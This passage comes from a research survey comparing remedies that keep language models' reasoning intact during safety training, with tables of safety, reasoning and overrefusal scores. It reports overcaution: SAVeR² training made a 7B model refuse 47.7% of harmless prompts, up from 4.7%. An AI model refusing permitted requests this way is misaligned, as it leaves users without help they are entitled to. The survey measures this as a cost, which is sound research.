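Reinforcement learning made both models safer and slightly raised their average reasoning scores. But imitating STAR-1 hadn't lowered the averages either, so there was no overall loss for reinforcement learning to prevent. A harder test would use prompts from R2D-R1, which had lowered Qwen3's score by almost eight points.

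*SAVeR²* combines several remedies. The model first imitates 100 safe responses. It then trains with GRPO on a mixture of safety and reasoning problems, with projection whenever their gradients conflict. Instead of one verdict on safety, GPT-4o gives separate rewards for considering whether the request is harmful, avoiding harmful content, keeping the thinking and answer consistent, and offering useful advice. These are average scores on two mathematics tests, two programming tests and MMLU for three DeepSeek models:

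| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.94 | 65.50 | 73.35 |
| Imitation of STAR-1 | 43.45 | 61.46 | 68.70 |
| GRPO with one safety reward | 44.21 | 61.75 | 72.49 |
| SAVeR² | 47.39 | 64.82 | 73.84 |

Plain reinforcement learning lost less than imitation at every model size, but the 7B model still lost 3.8 points, so training a model on its own responses doesn't always protect it from the effects of a narrow reward. SAVeR² roughly preserved the averages and greatly improved safety. The 7B model's safety average rose from 44.0 to 92.8, although its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The AIME gains in the smallest and largest models amount to one extra problem each.

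When Sun, Liu and colleagues removed either the reasoning problems or the projection from the method, the 7B version's MATH-500 score fell from 93.1 to 90.6. Each drop is only about 1.4 standard errors, so the experiment can't show which part matters more. The full method also takes a lot of computing hardware. Applying it to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, took 1,024 chips. The model's MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

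SAVeR² training also made the 7B model refuse more harmless prompts, which the reasoning scores don't measure. Across three tests of overrefusal, it refused 47.7% of harmless prompts, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced this to 22.3%, with a small drop in safety. The safety scores published alongside the reasoning results match the version trained without those prompts, so the preserved reasoning and the lower rate of overrefusal appear to come from two different models.

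### Comparing the remedies

The first five rows below come from the same experiment by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, so readers can compare them directly. The other rows come from studies with different tests and training. The last column shows whether the researchers also tried the remedy on helpfulness tuning.

| Remedy | Model | Safety, before and after | Reasoning, before and after | Overrefusal | Helpfulness too? |
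|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT, then DPO) | Qwen2.5-7B | StrongReject 44.8 → 95.5 | GPQA 34.2 → 31.0 | Not measured | – |
| General data | Qwen2.5-7B | StrongReject 44.8 → 73.2 | GPQA 34.2 → 28.5 | Not measured | No |
| Merging | Qwen2.5-7B | StrongReject 44.8 → 73.4 | GPQA 34.2 → 31.1 | Not measured | Yes |
| LoRA | Qwen2.5-7B | StrongReject 44.8 → 100 | GPQA 34.2 → 21.0 | Not measured | Yes |
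| Gradient projection | Qwen2.5-7B | StrongReject 44.8 → 97.1 | GPQA 34.2 → 31.3 | Not measured | No |
| Mixed SFT in Arabic | Qwen2.5-7B | Harmful prompts refused 69.9% → 92.4% | Not measured | 8.3% → 18.6% | No |
| Selected 5% of pairs | Qwen2.5-7B | Preference accuracy 44.1% → 52.5% | GSM8K 84.1 → 83.9 | Not measured | Yes |
| Null-space projection | Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench attacks 13.8% → 0.5% | Three mathematics tests 64.8 → 65.3 | Not measured | No |
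| Reinforcement learning on STAR-1 | DeepSeek 7B | AttaQ 0.37 → 0.78 | Four tests 54.5 → 55.9 | Not measured | No |
| SAVeR² | DeepSeek 7B | Safety average 44.0 → 92.8 | Five tests 65.5 → 64.8 | 4.7% → 47.7% | No |

Selecting pairs is the only remedy here that researchers tested for both safety and helpfulness tuning with the same models, settings and reasoning tests. It nearly eliminated the loss of reasoning in both cases, though selecting a random 5% of pairs achieved most of that improvement. The two projection methods have the clearest explanation for why they should protect reasoning. Their formulas don't refer to safety, so they would apply equally well to gradients from helpfulness data. Niu and colleagues could have tested this on their Llama model, whose mathematics score fell 7.5 points after helpfulness tuning, slightly more than after safety tuning.
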